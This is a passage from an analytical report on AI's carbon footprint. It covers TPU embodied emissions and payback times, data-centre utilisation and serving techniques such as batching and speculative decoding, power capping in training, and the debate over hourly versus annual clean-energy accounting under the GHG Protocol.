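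The study's per-step figures for the two training jobs suggest that the last assumption is too generous. In the fine-tuning job, the v6e's embodied emissions, spread over six years, were 0.057 grams per step, and it saved 0.085 grams per step in operation. It would therefore take about four years (0.057 ÷ 0.085 × 6) to save as much as its embodied emissions. For the human-feedback job, it would take about three years. With location-based accounting, the times fall to about 1.5 and 1.1 years.

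Clean electricity makes replacing chips less worthwhile because there are fewer operational emissions to save. In the regions where clean energy covered over 90% of Google's consumption hour by hour, its electricity averaged 31 grams per kWh in 2023. At that level, the time needed to offset the new chip's embodied emissions rises from 1.3 years to about 5.6, nearly the chip's whole life. On the two training jobs, the v6e would not offset them within six years.

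The most doubtful assumption is that the old chips stop running. If a company keeps them for other work, the new chips add emissions without reducing those from the old ones, although buying new chips may still be a better way to expand than buying more of the old type. Google was using its v5e chips more heavily in January 2026 than in October 2024, which also narrowed the v6e's advantage. A payback time of 1.3 years is a reason to choose the v6e for new capacity, but it does not show that Google's emissions fell when it introduced the chip.

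### Should embodied emissions guide design?

Chip designers disagree about whether to treat embodied emissions as a target alongside speed and energy use. Andrew Chien, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, argued against doing so on the blog of SIGARCH, a professional society for computer architects, and a group of researchers replied there.

Chien's first objection is that embodied emissions depend more on the factory than on the design. Intel made one of its server processors with over 90% renewable energy, while other manufacturers used about 12%. By Chien's estimate, this difference alone could make the embodied emissions of similar chips differ by a factor of eight. A designer using the dirtier factory would have to shrink the chip to an eighth of its size to match the cleaner factory's emissions. Researchers replying to Chien say that new tools can account for differences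 between factories, and that designers find operational emissions useful even though these also vary widely with time and place.

Chien also thinks chip companies could solve the problem by paying for clean electricity. He estimated that supplying the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC would cost $1.4 billion, a small fraction of the profits of customers such as Apple. The reply calls this far too optimistic. Recent wind farms in Taiwan cost 7.7 times as much per megawatt as Chien assumed, and they usually produce much less than their maximum. TSMC accounts for less than a fifth of the electricity used by the five largest chipmakers. Chip factories also release powerful greenhouse gases directly, and at many of them these emissions exceed those from electricity.

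The reply is more convincing on this point, but clean electricity would still help a lot. Schneider and colleagues cite TSMC's report that about half of its emissions come from purchased energy, and calculate that running TPU factories on 90% clean energy would cut manufacturing emissions by 47%.

A third dispute is about accounting. Chien warns that several companies in a supply chain can count the same manufacturing emissions, so adding them to operational emissions gives manufacturing too much weight. The researchers point out that the GHG Protocol prohibits adding up supply-chain emissions across companies, and that a single company's categories do not overlap.

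Company reports that follow the accounting rules can still give a misleading picture of how much manufacturing contributes to a chip's lifetime emissions. A company must report all the emissions from making a machine in the year it buys it, even if it uses the machine for six years. A company that is rapidly building data centres will therefore report an especially high share from manufacturing. In Google's 2023 report, about 32% of emissions came from making hardware, including consumer devices. Over the life of a TPU, manufacturing accounts for about 25% of emissions under market-based accounting.

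Schneider and colleagues advise designers of AI accelerators to work on energy efficiency first, because operational emissions make up about 70–80% of a TPU's total by market-based accounting and about 90% by location-based accounting. With 90% clean energy on an hourly basis, however, operational emissions would fall to about 40% of the TPU v6e's total. Embodied emissions will therefore matter more to designers as electricity gets cleaner.

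Patterson and colleagues concluded in 2022 that making information technology equipment was probably a bigger climate problem than running it. Their conclusion is consistent with the TPU results because it covered equipment of all kinds. Manufacturers made about 1.7 billion mobile phones in 2021 but only 12 million data-centre servers, and a phone uses very little power for much of its life.

The embodied emissions of different companies' hardware are difficult to compare. According to Schneider and colleagues, researchers at Meta in 2022 estimated the emissions of a whole GPU server at 1,808 kg by extrapolating from Apple's figures for a desktop computer. The TPU machines range from about 2,300 to 4,672 kg. Published estimates for six ordinary servers range even more widely, from 423 to 15,593 kg. The researchers who replied to Chien say that Meta and Microsoft now study their supply chains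 in detail, and that independent experts typically check the results.

Even without exact figures, companies can reduce embodied emissions by using hardware for longer and reusing its parts. The reply to Chien suggests moving memory modules from old servers into new ones. This looks promising for the v6e, since the extra memory in its server was the main reason its manufacturing emissions rose.

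## Data-centre overhead, machine utilisation and serving software

Even an efficient chip wastes energy if its building needs a lot of cooling or if the chip is lightly used. The largest technology companies have already removed most of the waste from cooling and power conversion. They can still save a good deal of energy by keeping machines busy and running models with better software.

### What PUE leaves out

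Google's data centres have an average PUE of 1.09, according to Elsworth and colleagues. Lowering PUE from the industry average of about 1.58 to 1.09 cuts total energy by 31%. With overhead, the 1,170 MWh that GPT-3's processors used would have come to about 1,850 MWh in the average data centre and 1,275 MWh in Google's.

Google has little left to gain from reducing data-centre overhead. A perfect PUE of 1.00 would cut its electricity use by only another 8%, and no real data centre reaches that, because computers need some cooling and power conversion always loses some energy. Elsworth and colleagues also report that Google's data centres deliver over six times as much computing per unit of electricity as they did five years earlier. The large cloud companies already had a PUE of about 1.10 in 2020, so nearly all of that gain must have come from chips, software and busier machines.

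Reducing overhead can also increase water use. Google cools many of its data centres by evaporating water because this takes less electricity, and it consumes about 1.15 litres for every kWh that reaches the computers. Where water is scarce, the company plans to cool new data centres with air in normal operation, which may reduce its PUE advantage.

The bigger weakness of PUE is that it counts all electricity that reaches the computers as useful, even when they are idle. Suppose a site uses 1,000 kWh for computing and 90 kWh for overhead, a PUE of 1.09. If the operator switches off idle servers that were using 200 kWh and overhead falls to 80 kWh, total energy drops by 19%, but the PUE worsens slightly to 1.10.

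Google's upper estimate of a twofold saving from efficient data centres includes the effect of busier servers, but Patterson and colleagues left this effect out of their 2021 calculations because power usage effectiveness (PUE) is much easier to measure.

### Idle machines and uneven demand

A processor draws static power whenever it is on, and dynamic power in proportion to the work its circuits do. In an example from Chung and colleagues, a processor uses only 60% of its computing units during a job, so about 40% of its static power is wasted.

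In *DynamoLLM* (2025), Stojkovic, Zhang and colleagues from the University of Illinois and Microsoft found that the eight H100 GPUs in a server drew 550 watts in total when idle. Loading a 70-billion-parameter model raised this to 880 watts before any requests arrived. That is about a sixth of the GPUs' combined rating of 5,600 watts, but GPUs usually draw far less than their rating when generating text. These measurements also exclude the rest of the server.

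Energy use rises much more slowly than workload. Stojkovic and colleagues ran the same model at 650 and at 4,000 tokens per second for the same length of time, using the lowest-energy set-up they found for each load. The higher load was about six times as large but used only 1.4 times as much energy, so each token needed 77% less.

Keeping machines this busy all day is difficult because people use chatbots at similar times. In a week of request logs from Microsoft's Azure cloud, peak demand for a conversation service was 1.7 times the average and 3.3 times the lowest level. For a coding service, the peak was 2.8 times the average and almost 35 times the lowest level. If each service had just enough machines for its peak, the conversation service would use 59% of its capacity on average and the coding service 36%. Keeping spare machines for breakdowns would lower both figures.

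Companies can give spare machines other work. *Sustainable AI* (Wu, Raghavendra and colleagues, 2022) describes how Meta frees up to a quarter of its web servers in quiet hours and can use them for jobs such as training. The same paper shows that research can be wasteful too, since most of Meta's model experiments used only 30–50% of their GPUs' capacity.

A GPU can run programs constantly while using little of its capacity. Stojkovic and colleagues distinguish the share of time in which a GPU is running any program from the share of its capacity that the program occupies. Other parts of the machine can also limit the GPU's output. When Chung and colleagues gave models images along with text, the CPU had to prepare the images first and sometimes could not keep up. Energy per token was 1.1 to 5.2 times as high as for text alone, and in the case they examined most closely, the GPU had enough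 free memory for more requests.

### Google's 43% reduction on the same chips

In work published by Google, Huang and Patterson report that the compute carbon intensity (CCI) of the TPU v5e, its lifetime emissions per operation, fell by 43% between October 2024 and January 2026. The chip type did not change over this period, and they attribute the fall to a 72% increase in average utilisation.

About half of the fall came from a drop in the market-based carbon intensity of Google's electricity. The earlier figure of 398 grams per exaFLOP used the 2023 intensity of 135 grams per kWh, while the later figure of 228 grams used the 2024 intensity of 94. The intensity fell because of Google's clean-energy purchases and changes in the electricity supply, and is unaffected by chip utilisation.

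The earlier figure consisted of 295 grams from operation and 103 from manufacture and construction. If 72% higher utilisation means 72% more operations over a chip's life, the fall divides up roughly like this:

| | Grams of CO2e per exaFLOP |
|---|---|
| TPU v5e, October 2024 | 398 |
| Lower carbon intensity of electricity | −90 |
| Embodied emissions spread over more operations | −43 |
| Less energy per operation | −37 |
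| TPU v5e, January 2026 | 228 |

If the 2023 carbon intensity had applied throughout, CCI would have fallen by about 24%. Energy per operation fell by about 18%, as each chip did 72% more work while drawing about 40% more power. These savings are still valuable because the company did not have to buy new chips.

The same check leaves no improvement for the TPU v6e. Its CCI fell by 20%, from 156 grams to 125, but the lower carbon intensity alone would have cut it to about 120.

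Both calculations are approximate, because Google adjusts its figures statistically for differences in use and the mix of jobs on the chips may have changed over the 15 months. Elsworth and colleagues attribute a 1.4-fold reduction in the Gemini assistant's energy per prompt over one year to better utilisation, which is consistent with the effect on the v5e.

### Batching and the time users wait

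Serving software fills a chip mainly by batching requests. If the software waited for every answer in a batch to finish, short answers would leave gaps while long ones continued. Modern software therefore rearranges the batch after every token:

1. New requests wait in a queue.
2. The model writes one token for each request in the current batch.
3. Requests with complete answers leave the batch.
4. Waiting requests take their places, and the model writes the next round of tokens.

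Chung and colleagues found that larger batches cut energy per token by a factor of three to five. The benefit levels off once the GPU is busy, which happened at a batch size of around 512 requests for a Qwen3 coding model with 30 billion parameters on one B200. For DeepSeek's R1 on eight B200s, energy per token was still falling at the largest batch that fitted in memory.

Processing more requests together slows each answer, because each round of tokens takes longer. Chung, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark*, worked out how much energy a chatbot could save if it wrote no faster than people read. They allowed an average of 100 milliseconds per token, or about 7.5 words per second. For Llama 3.1 8B, the most energy-efficient set-up within that limit took 77 milliseconds per token and used 44% less energy per answer than the fastest set-up.

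Large batches work for chatbots because people read the answer while the model is still writing it. But someone who asks for a program usually needs all of it before they can use it. The wait is worse with reasoning models, because the user waits for long hidden steps before the answer starts. Qwen3 32B wrote about 7,000 tokens on average for difficult problems, which would take nine minutes at 77 milliseconds each. Large batches are therefore less able to offset the extra energy that reasoning needs.

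### Stored keys and values

A language model stores the attention keys and values for each token so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again for every new token. For a 100-token prompt and a 400-token answer, a model without these stored values would process 100 tokens to write the first token of the answer, 101 to write the second, and so on, for a total of nearly 120,000. With them, it processes each token once, for a total of about 500.

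The energy saving is smaller than 240-fold, because a chip can process many tokens in parallel while it reads the parameters once. Practically all serving software already stores keys and values, so a company could not claim this as a new saving. Elsworth and colleagues include the method among Google's efficiency techniques but do not measure its effect separately.

The store of keys and values takes up memory that could otherwise hold more requests, so a small model, which usually uses less energy than a larger one, can end up using more. In a 2025 study, Chung and colleagues tested two of Microsoft's Phi-3 models on an A100. Phi-3 Mini has 3.8 billion parameters and Phi-3 Small has 7 billion, but Mini needs three times as much memory for keys and values. With large batches, Phi-3 Small used less energy per answer because it could handle more requests at once.

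### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding saves the large model some of its readings of the parameters by letting a small model guess ahead:

1. A small draft model writes the next few tokens.
2. The large model checks them all in one pass, which takes little longer than writing a single token if the chip is mostly waiting for memory.
3. The software keeps the guesses up to the first one that the large model rejects, and adds one token from the large model itself.

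If the draft model proposes *k* tokens and each has the same chance *a* of passing the check, the average number of tokens gained per pass is:

> (1 − *a*^(*k*+1)) ÷ (1 − *a*)

With four guessed tokens and an 80% chance of accepting each, the large model produces an average of 3.4 tokens per pass. It reads its parameters once instead of 3.4 times, and the user gets the answer sooner. With the right checking rule, the quality of the answer stays the same.

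But the large model also does the arithmetic for five positions to gain 3.4 tokens, about 1.5 times the usual amount per token, and the draft model needs energy too. This is worthwhile on a lightly loaded chip, where reading the parameters uses most of the energy. On a busy chip, a large batch already shares each reading among many users, and the extra arithmetic may use more energy than the method saves. In a mixture-of-experts model, checking several tokens at once also means reading more experts. The savings from batching and speculative decoding therefore partly overlap, and multiplying them together would overstate the total. Elsworth and colleagues write that the method lets Google serve more responses with fewer accelerators, but they give no energy figure.

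### Separate machines for prompts and answers

A language model processes all the tokens of a prompt in parallel, which keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy. But it writes the answer one token at a time, and the chip spends much of that time waiting for data from memory. On a shared machine, processing a long prompt can delay the next token for other users.

*Splitwise* (2023), a paper on a Microsoft system, proposes reading the prompt on one machine and writing the answer on another. The first machine sends the stored keys and values to the second over the network. The operator can then choose suitable hardware and batch sizes for each job. The design achieved 2.35 times the throughput of existing ones within the same cost and power budgets. This would mean 57% less energy per request if the machines used their whole power budget in both cases, but the budget is only an upper limit, so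 the actual saving could be different.

Moving the stored keys and values takes time and energy, but should take little of either for most prompts. The model with grouped-query attention described earlier stores 5 gigabytes for 100,000 tokens, so a 1,000-token prompt would require moving about 50 megabytes, which takes about a millisecond over a link that carries 50 gigabytes per second.

Using separate machines to read prompts and write answers also makes it easier to save power. According to *Splitwise*, machines that write answers hardly slow down when the operator caps their GPUs at half of maximum power, whereas machines that read prompts are much more sensitive to a cap. *DualScale* (2026) adjusts the GPUs' clock speed for each job while still meeting targets for delay.

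### Matching machines to demand

Slowing a chip's clock can save energy because it lets the chip run at a lower voltage. The dynamic energy of each operation is roughly proportional to the square of the voltage, so a 10% lower voltage saves about 19% of that energy. But the job may also take longer, and the chip draws static power throughout, so the slowest speed does not always use the least energy. When Stojkovic and colleagues ran a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on long prompts with long answers, the chips used 10% less energy at 1.6 gigahertz than at 2.0, and 8% less than at 1.2.

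The best set-up also depends on the request. Long prompts with long answers needed all eight GPUs to meet the delay limits. For short prompts with short answers, two GPUs at 1.2 gigahertz were enough, and they used 40% less energy than eight GPUs at 1.6 gigahertz. A company therefore wastes a lot of energy if it runs short requests on the set-up that long ones need.

DynamoLLM, the system that Stojkovic and colleagues built, adjusts all of this automatically:

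1. It predicts the length of the answer and sorts each request into one of nine types, by short, medium or long prompt and answer.
2. It sends the request to a group of servers that handles that type.
3. For each group, it chooses the number of servers, the number of GPUs per copy of the model and the clock speed that use the least energy within the delay limits.
4. As demand changes, it resizes the groups, and merges them when there are too few requests to fill each one.

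The latency limits were 0.25 to 2 seconds for the first token, depending on prompt length, and 100 milliseconds for each later token. In tests with Azure's request logs, DynamoLLM stayed within these limits and cut GPU energy by an average of 52%, operational emissions by 38% and the customer's cost by 61%. Emissions would fall less than energy if much of the energy was saved when the grid was relatively clean.

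A company is unlikely to halve its electricity use this way. The 52% saving covers only GPUs, and much of it probably depends on the gap between peak and average demand. A company that already fills the quiet hours with training has fewer idle machines to slow down or switch off. The system can also choose a bad set-up when it predicts the length of an answer wrongly, although it has ways to limit the damage.

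Google does something similar for Gemini, moving models between machines in near real time as demand shifts. In the measurements of idle GPUs, a server with a model loaded but no requests drew 60% more power than an empty one, which suggests why this is worthwhile. But loading a large model takes time, so a company has to keep some copies ready or make users wait when demand rises suddenly.

Larger batches and slower clock speeds also use the same spare time. If an answer is due in ten seconds and could be ready in six, the operator can use the other four to process a larger batch or to run the processor more slowly. *BEAM*, a 2026 paper on serving software, argues that systems that adjust only batch size or only clock speed miss the best combination.

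### Meta's 800-fold saving

Wu and colleagues at Meta report a far larger saving from combining such techniques on a Transformer that the company used for translation. Four changes cut the energy for serving the model by a factor of about 810, compared with originally running it on ordinary processors.

| Change | Saving | Energy left, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse of stored results | 6.7 times | 15% |
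| GPUs instead of ordinary processors | 10.1 times | 1.5% |
| 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers | 2.4 times | 0.6% |
| Better GPU programs | 5 times | 0.12% |

The four factors do multiply to 812, so the total is consistent. Whether anyone else could repeat it depends on where they start.

Meta's model turned text into lists of numbers that several of its products could use, and the company saved the lists for frequently used text instead of recalculating them. This kind of caching is different from the storage of keys and values. If looking up a saved list took almost no energy, a factor of 6.7 would mean that about 85% of the work was repetition. Much less of a chatbot's work would be repetition, because people phrase their questions differently and the answer depends on the conversation so far.

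The gains from GPUs and 16-bit numbers come to a factor of 24, mostly because the baseline was outdated. Large language models have run on accelerators with 16-bit numbers for years. Moving to 8-bit numbers saved 27% on average in Yang and Armour's tests, much less than Meta's factor of 2.4.

The last change could still help other companies. A GPU normally runs a model as a series of small programs called kernels, each of which reads from memory and writes its results back. Meta combined the model's steps into a single kernel, which avoids much of this memory traffic and the pauses between kernels. Common serving software now includes many combined kernels, but often lacks them at first for new model designs. Pina and De Silva more than halved the energy use of a mixture-of-experts model with better code of this kind. A company with a modern chatbot might therefore hope for some of Meta's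 factor of 5 from this change, but very little of the remaining factor of 160.

The gains were much smaller across Meta's AI systems as a whole. Wu and colleagues report that improvements to models, software, data centres and hardware cut power use by an average of 20% every six months. Four such cuts would total 59% over two years, but they report a net reduction of 28.5% because Meta was expanding its systems at the same time. That figure does not seem to be a fall in total consumption. The paper's chart compares power use with and without the improvements, and according to its caption, AI's overall electricity demand kept rising.

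### Power limits and clock control in training

No users are waiting for each token during training, so developers can save energy by running the chips more slowly if they accept a later finish. The simplest method is to cap each GPU's power. Researchers at MIT reported in 2022 that capping V100s at 150 watts instead of 250 while training a language model cut energy use by about 14% and lengthened training by about 7%.

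The longer run also uses the hardware for more time, so it accounts for a larger share of the hardware's embodied emissions. If embodied emissions made up a quarter of the total, as they do for Google's TPUs under market-based accounting, a 14% energy saving with a 7% delay would cut total emissions by about 9%.

Zeus, a system that You, Chung and Chowdhury at the University of Michigan published in 2023, looks for the best compromise between energy and time. It tries different power limits and batch sizes and chooses the combination with the lowest cost:

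> cost = *η* × energy + (1 − *η*) × maximum power × training time

The developer sets *η* between 0, where only time counts, and 1, where only energy counts. Zeus cut energy use by 15–76% compared with the usual batch size at full power. That range covers several kinds of model, all small by today's standards, and includes savings from changing the batch size. Developers of large language models have usually already chosen the batch size carefully, so they should expect smaller savings.

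Perseus, a 2024 system from the same group, saves energy without making the job take longer. A large model often runs as a pipeline, with different layers on different GPUs. The layers rarely divide into equal amounts of work, so some GPUs finish early and wait for the slowest. Perseus slows the faster GPUs so that they finish just in time.

Suppose a GPU works for 80 milliseconds of every 100 and then waits. It draws 100 watts of static power throughout and another 300 watts while it works, so each round takes 10 joules of static energy and 24 of dynamic energy. If it runs at 80% of its clock speed, the same work takes the full 100 milliseconds. If the lower clock speed allows its voltage to drop by 10%, the dynamic energy falls to about 19.4 joules. The total then falls from 34 joules to about 29.4, a saving of 13% with no loss of time.

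Perseus can also slow down whole pipelines when another falls behind, for instance because its GPUs are overheating. In tests that included models of GPT-3's design, it cut energy use by up to 30% without slowing training. The saving depends on how much time GPUs would otherwise spend waiting, so a developer who has already divided the work evenly will gain less.

*DualScale* points out that training jobs are long and predictable, which makes them suited to this kind of control. Perseus can measure a few rounds and then apply the same plan to thousands more. Perseus does little to reduce the static power that GPUs draw while they wait for data or for each other. *Kareus* (2026), by Wu, Chung and Chowdhury, aims to reduce static and dynamic energy together.

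## Location, timing and clean-energy purchases

The same training run emits far less carbon where electricity comes from wind, water or nuclear power than where it comes from coal. Google's fourth practice, "map", is to choose locations with cleaner electricity.

Training suits this practice because no user is waiting for a reply. The developer needs one site with enough linked chips and can send the training text there over optical fibre, which is cheaper and more efficient than sending electricity the same distance. Serving is harder to move because companies spread it over many sites to keep delays short.

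Distance matters less for a chatbot than for a search engine. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a round trip to a data centre 5,000 kilometres away adds about 50 milliseconds. That is at most a fifth of the time Stojkovic and colleagues allowed for the first token. A company could therefore send some requests across a continent if it had spare accelerators at the other end and no privacy law required the users' data to stay in their region.

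### Differences between sites

In 2021 Patterson and co-authors published the carbon intensity of several Google sites in the months when the company trained models there. They wrote that they were amazed by how much the place and time of training mattered. Some colleagues who read early drafts moved a large language model's training to a cleaner data centre.

| Site | Date | Local grid (kg CO2e per kWh) | After Google's hourly-matched purchases |
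|---|---|---|---|
| North Carolina | April 2020 | 0.201 | 0.177 |
| Georgia | October 2020 | 0.403 | 0.330 |
| Iowa | December 2020 | 0.478 | 0.080 |
| Taiwan | September 2019 | 0.545 | 0.545 |

Google trained T5 in Taiwan, where 86 MWh of electricity produced 47 tonnes of CO2e. At the carbon intensity of North Carolina's grid, the same energy would have produced about 17 tonnes, a 2.7-fold reduction. That is the largest difference between local grids in the table, and it is well below the 5- to 10-fold reduction Google claims for choosing a location. The difference reaches 6.8-fold only after Google subtracts its clean-energy purchases.

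Some grids differ by that much even without any clean-energy purchases. The best-known example is BLOOM, an open language model from 2022 with 176 billion parameters. An international group of researchers trained it on a public supercomputer in France, which gets most of its electricity from nuclear power. Sasha Luccioni and colleagues put the grid's carbon intensity at 57 grams per kWh, about a seventh of the US average that Google's researchers used for GPT-3.

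BLOOM's processors used 433 MWh, or about 520 MWh with the data centre's PUE of 1.20, which produced about 30 tonnes of emissions. GPT-3, which is almost the same size, emitted 552 tonnes. BLOOM's emissions were lower by a factor of 7.5 because of its location and by a further factor of about 2.5 because it used less energy. On average US electricity, BLOOM would have emitted about 220 tonnes.

### Where Iowa's low figure comes from

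Iowa's grid had a carbon intensity of 0.478 kg per kWh, above the US average of 0.429, so moving a training run there from an average American site without buying clean energy would have raised its emissions by 11%. Google's purchases of wind power, which was plentiful day and night, lowered the data centre's figure to 0.080. If the rest of its electricity had the grid's average intensity, the purchases covered about 83% of its consumption.

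Google's wind power does not reach the data centre through a line of its own. The 2021 paper describes how a typical contract works:

1. Google agrees to buy a wind farm's electricity for many years at a fixed price, along with certificates that prove the electricity is renewable.
2. It sells the electricity on the wholesale market at whatever the price is that day.
3. The data centre buys ordinary electricity from the local utility.
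4. Google sets the certificates against the electricity that the data centre used.

The fixed price gives the wind farm's owner a reliable income, which makes it easier to borrow for construction. By September 2019 Google had signed over 50 long-term contracts, which it says led to more than $7 billion of new investment. Patterson and colleagues acknowledge that electricity from the grid can't be traced to its source, but argue that the overall effect is the same as if Google used the wind power itself.

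The "gross" emissions in the main chart of Google's 2022 paper are roughly equivalent to the "net" emissions in its 2021 paper. In 2021, gross emissions were those of the local grid before any purchases, and net emissions took the hourly-matched purchases into account. In 2022, Patterson and colleagues again defined gross emissions as those before any compensating action. But according to the chart's caption, the gross figures follow Google's hourly method and leave out only its annual renewable-energy credits.

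The change affects the savings that Google reports for location. In the 2022 paper's main example, energy use falls 83-fold and emissions fall 747-fold, so location accounts for a factor of 9. That factor compares the average American grid, without clean-energy purchases, to a Google site after purchases. The comparison between GPT-3, at 0.429 kg per kWh, and GLaM in Oklahoma, at 0.088, appears to mix the two methods in the same way. A customer who rents computers at such a site benefits from both the local grid and Google's clean-energy contracts, but a company that builds its own data centre next door benefits only from the grid.

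### Annual certificates and hourly matching

Under the current rules for market-based accounting, a company can match its electricity use with clean-energy certificates over a whole year. Google's stricter method, 24/7 carbon-free energy, requires clean energy from the same grid in the same hour, so a surplus in one hour can't offset a shortfall in another.

Suppose a data centre uses 100 MWh by day and 100 MWh by night. Its wind contract supplies 50 MWh by day and 150 MWh by night.

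| | Clean energy counted | Electricity not covered | Emissions at 0.478 tonnes per MWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual matching | 200 MWh | 0 | 0 |
| Hourly matching | 150 MWh | 50 MWh | 24 tonnes |

Google's carbon intensity depends heavily on the accounting method. In 2025 David Patterson, lead author of both papers, reported on the SIGARCH blog that the company's figure for 2023 would be 212 grams per kWh by the hourly method, compared with 135 by market-based accounting and 366 by location-based accounting. Requiring clean energy to match the place and hour of consumption therefore removes a third of the reduction that Google can claim under the current rules.

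Patterson mainly criticized unbundled certificates, which a company buys separately from the electricity they came from. They are cheap, and a company can count them against power it used at any time that year, even far away on the same continent. Patterson argued that they barely reduce emissions and are unlikely to lead to clean-energy projects beyond those already planned. A wind farm that already covers its costs will run whether or not anyone buys its certificates.

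Unbundled certificates covered 58% of Amazon's energy and 53% of Microsoft's in 2023, according to figures that Patterson took from the Financial Times. Google used none. Amazon reported 15.7 million tonnes of emissions by the location-based method and 2.8 million by the market-based one. Microsoft's figures were 8.1 million and 0.4 million.

Patterson works at Google and was criticising its competitors, but the GHG Protocol, which sets the reporting rules, has made much the same point. Its *Scope 2 Technical Working Group Progress Update* acknowledges that companies can report zero emissions by buying certificates that may not help to clean up the grid. Microsoft has since announced that it will stop buying unbundled certificates.

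### Average and marginal emissions

Both annual and hourly matching divide up emissions that have already happened. A developer choosing a site may care more about how much a training run there would change total emissions. Estimating that requires the grid's marginal carbon intensity, which measures the change in emissions when demand rises slightly, rather than its average intensity.

A training run's footprint, calculated from the grid's average carbon intensity, can differ greatly from the emissions the run adds. For example, if a grid gets 80% of its electricity from wind and 20% from gas plants that emit 0.4 kg of CO2 per kWh, its average intensity is 0.08 kg per kWh, and a 100 MWh training run has a footprint of 8 tonnes. But if the wind farms are already producing all they can, a gas plant has to supply the extra electricity, so the run adds 40 tonnes. If the grid had so much wind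 that some turbines were standing idle, the same run could add almost nothing.

The main weakness of choosing a site by its average carbon intensity or its hourly-matched figure is that neither measures how much an additional training run changes emissions. Google's wind farms in Iowa produce the same amount whether or not one more model trains there. Moving a run to Iowa cuts emissions immediately only if it uses wind power that would otherwise go to waste, or if the marginal power plant there is cleaner than the one at the old site. The larger benefit comes later, if extra demand in Iowa leads Google to pay for more wind farms.

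In *Scope 2* (2025), the Harvard energy-policy scholar William Hogan objects to any rule that pairs one customer with one generator. Power flows along every parallel path through a grid, so nobody can trace it from one plant to one user. Only total supply and total demand have to balance. American regulators in the 1990s tried to organise electricity trading around imaginary paths between buyers and sellers, but failed. Hogan sees the same mistake in hourly matching, and would rather measure marginal emissions or put a price on carbon at the power station.

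Hogan is right about the physics, but the objection applies at least as much to the annual certificates that hourly matching would replace. Hogan also argues that the hour and place of an emission make no difference to the climate. That is true of a tonne of CO2 once it is in the air. The hour and place still affect how many tonnes an extra megawatt-hour causes, as Hogan's own preferred measure shows. (Hogan lists well over a hundred past and present consulting clients, including power companies, traders and grid operators.)

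Marginal accounting can overstate the credit companies claim for clean energy. Electricity Maps' *Why marginal emission factors are unsuitable for scope 2 accounting* gives the example of a grid where a coal plant emits 800 kg of CO2. Crediting a wind farm's whole output at the marginal rate implies that it avoided 1,600 kg, twice what the plant emitted. The marginal rate describes the effect of a small change, and the coal plant can't cut its emissions any further once it stops generating. Electricity Maps sells data on grid emissions, but its arithmetic is sound. The example is a good reason to report avoided emissions separately instead of subtracting them from a company's footprint.

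### The fight over the Scope 2 rules

In October 2025 the GHG Protocol proposed a revision requiring large organisations to match clean energy to their electricity use hour by hour in their market-based claims. The clean energy would also have to come from somewhere that could plausibly deliver it to the user. Smaller organisations could keep annual matching, and existing long-term contracts would get special treatment. Under the proposal, companies could no longer use the grid's average emissions rate for unmatched electricity. They would have to use the average rate for all electricity, clean or fossil, that nobody had claimed through contracts or certificates, or a fossil-fuel rate where no such average existed.

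The large technology companies disagree about the change. Google and Microsoft lead a group that wants more detailed accounting, while Amazon, Meta and Salesforce belong to the Emissions First Partnership, according to Kitco (2026). The partnership wants companies to invest in renewable energy on the dirtiest grids, regardless of where their data centres are. A new wind farm would probably avoid much more carbon in coal-dependent West Virginia, where average carbon intensity is about 840 grams per kWh, than in Seattle, which relies on hydroelectric power and averages about 80.

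Each side's position also fits what it already buys or sells. Under the change, Amazon would lose credit for many of its certificates. Google has spent years on hourly matching and would look better beside its competitors, although its own 2023 figure would have risen by 57%. The nuclear plant operator Constellation also supports the change, which would favour electricity available around the clock.

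The strongest practical objection is that stricter rules could lead companies to buy less clean energy. McDonnell (2025), in *Tech giants clash over how to measure their carbon footprint*, cites an association of large buyers that credits corporate contracts with 41% of the renewable energy added to the American grid in the previous decade. Companies with data centres in cloudy, windless regions, or those too small to get a good price, would have to choose between higher bills and higher reported emissions. Aaron Bergman of the think tank Resources for the Future expects that fewer companies would sign contracts.

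Modelling gives some support to hourly matching. Princeton researchers found in 2024 that annual matching had little effect on a grid's long-run emissions, because companies mostly paid for cheap wind and solar farms that would have been built anyway. Hourly matching did reduce emissions, but it cost more. It would probably do more for the climate than annual matching if most large buyers accepted the extra cost, but it could do less if most gave up on clean energy.

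The consultation, which closed in January 2026, brought nearly 1,100 responses, and most did not support the hourly rule. Only 22% of respondents, and 12% of businesses, strongly favoured it, according to Trellis' *What’s next for the GHG Protocol’s Scope 2 overhaul*. Many worried about costs, audits and discouraging buyers, while others thought the exemptions would weaken the rule too much. Gavin McCormick, who runs the nonprofit WattTime, argued for a third option, giving credit for projects on grids that burn a lot of fossil fuel, which he said would be cheap and still effective.

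The board that oversees the standard has moved towards a compromise. In an informal poll on 14 July 2026, described in GHG Protocol's *Independent Standard Board* (2026), a large majority supported developing two market-based measures. One would require clean energy that is new, local and matched in time, while the other would keep annual matching and broad geographic boundaries. Each would allow different public claims. The board has not decided whether companies would have to report both.

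The final standard, once expected in 2027, will also arrive later. The GHG Protocol is merging its rules with those of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and now plans a public consultation in the second quarter of 2027 and publication in the last quarter of 2028 (GHG Protocol, 2026). Until then, a company can still use annual certificates to report zero market-based emissions.

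Meanwhile, other pressure for hourly data is growing. The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), which checks companies' climate targets, has made hourly matching optional for now. But its new rules will require major energy users to disclose how closely their consumption matches renewable generation hour by hour, according to *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate '100% renewable' tariffs* (Wright, 2026). Google already tracks its clean energy with certificates that record the hour of generation, according to *A smarter way to track and buy clean energy* (Stauffer, 2026).

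### Does a green site push other work elsewhere?

Reviewers of the 2021 paper also objected that if a training run takes up space in a clean data centre, other work has to move to a dirtier one, and total emissions stay the same.

Moving a job to a site with cleaner electricity does not cut a company's emissions if an equally large job has to move the other way. Suppose one site has a carbon intensity of 0.08 kg per kWh, another has 0.48, and both are full. A developer who moves a 100 MWh run to the cleaner site reports a saving of 40 tonnes, but the job that moves to the other site emits 40 tonnes more.

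Patterson and colleagues answered that data centres have spare capacity because companies build them for peak demand. Cloud companies also buy more land than they need at first, so they can expand at clean sites. Google trains large models on dedicated machines, so training does not displace work that runs on ordinary processors. Google also pays for new wind and solar farms through its contracts, so its use of clean power does not leave less for everyone else.

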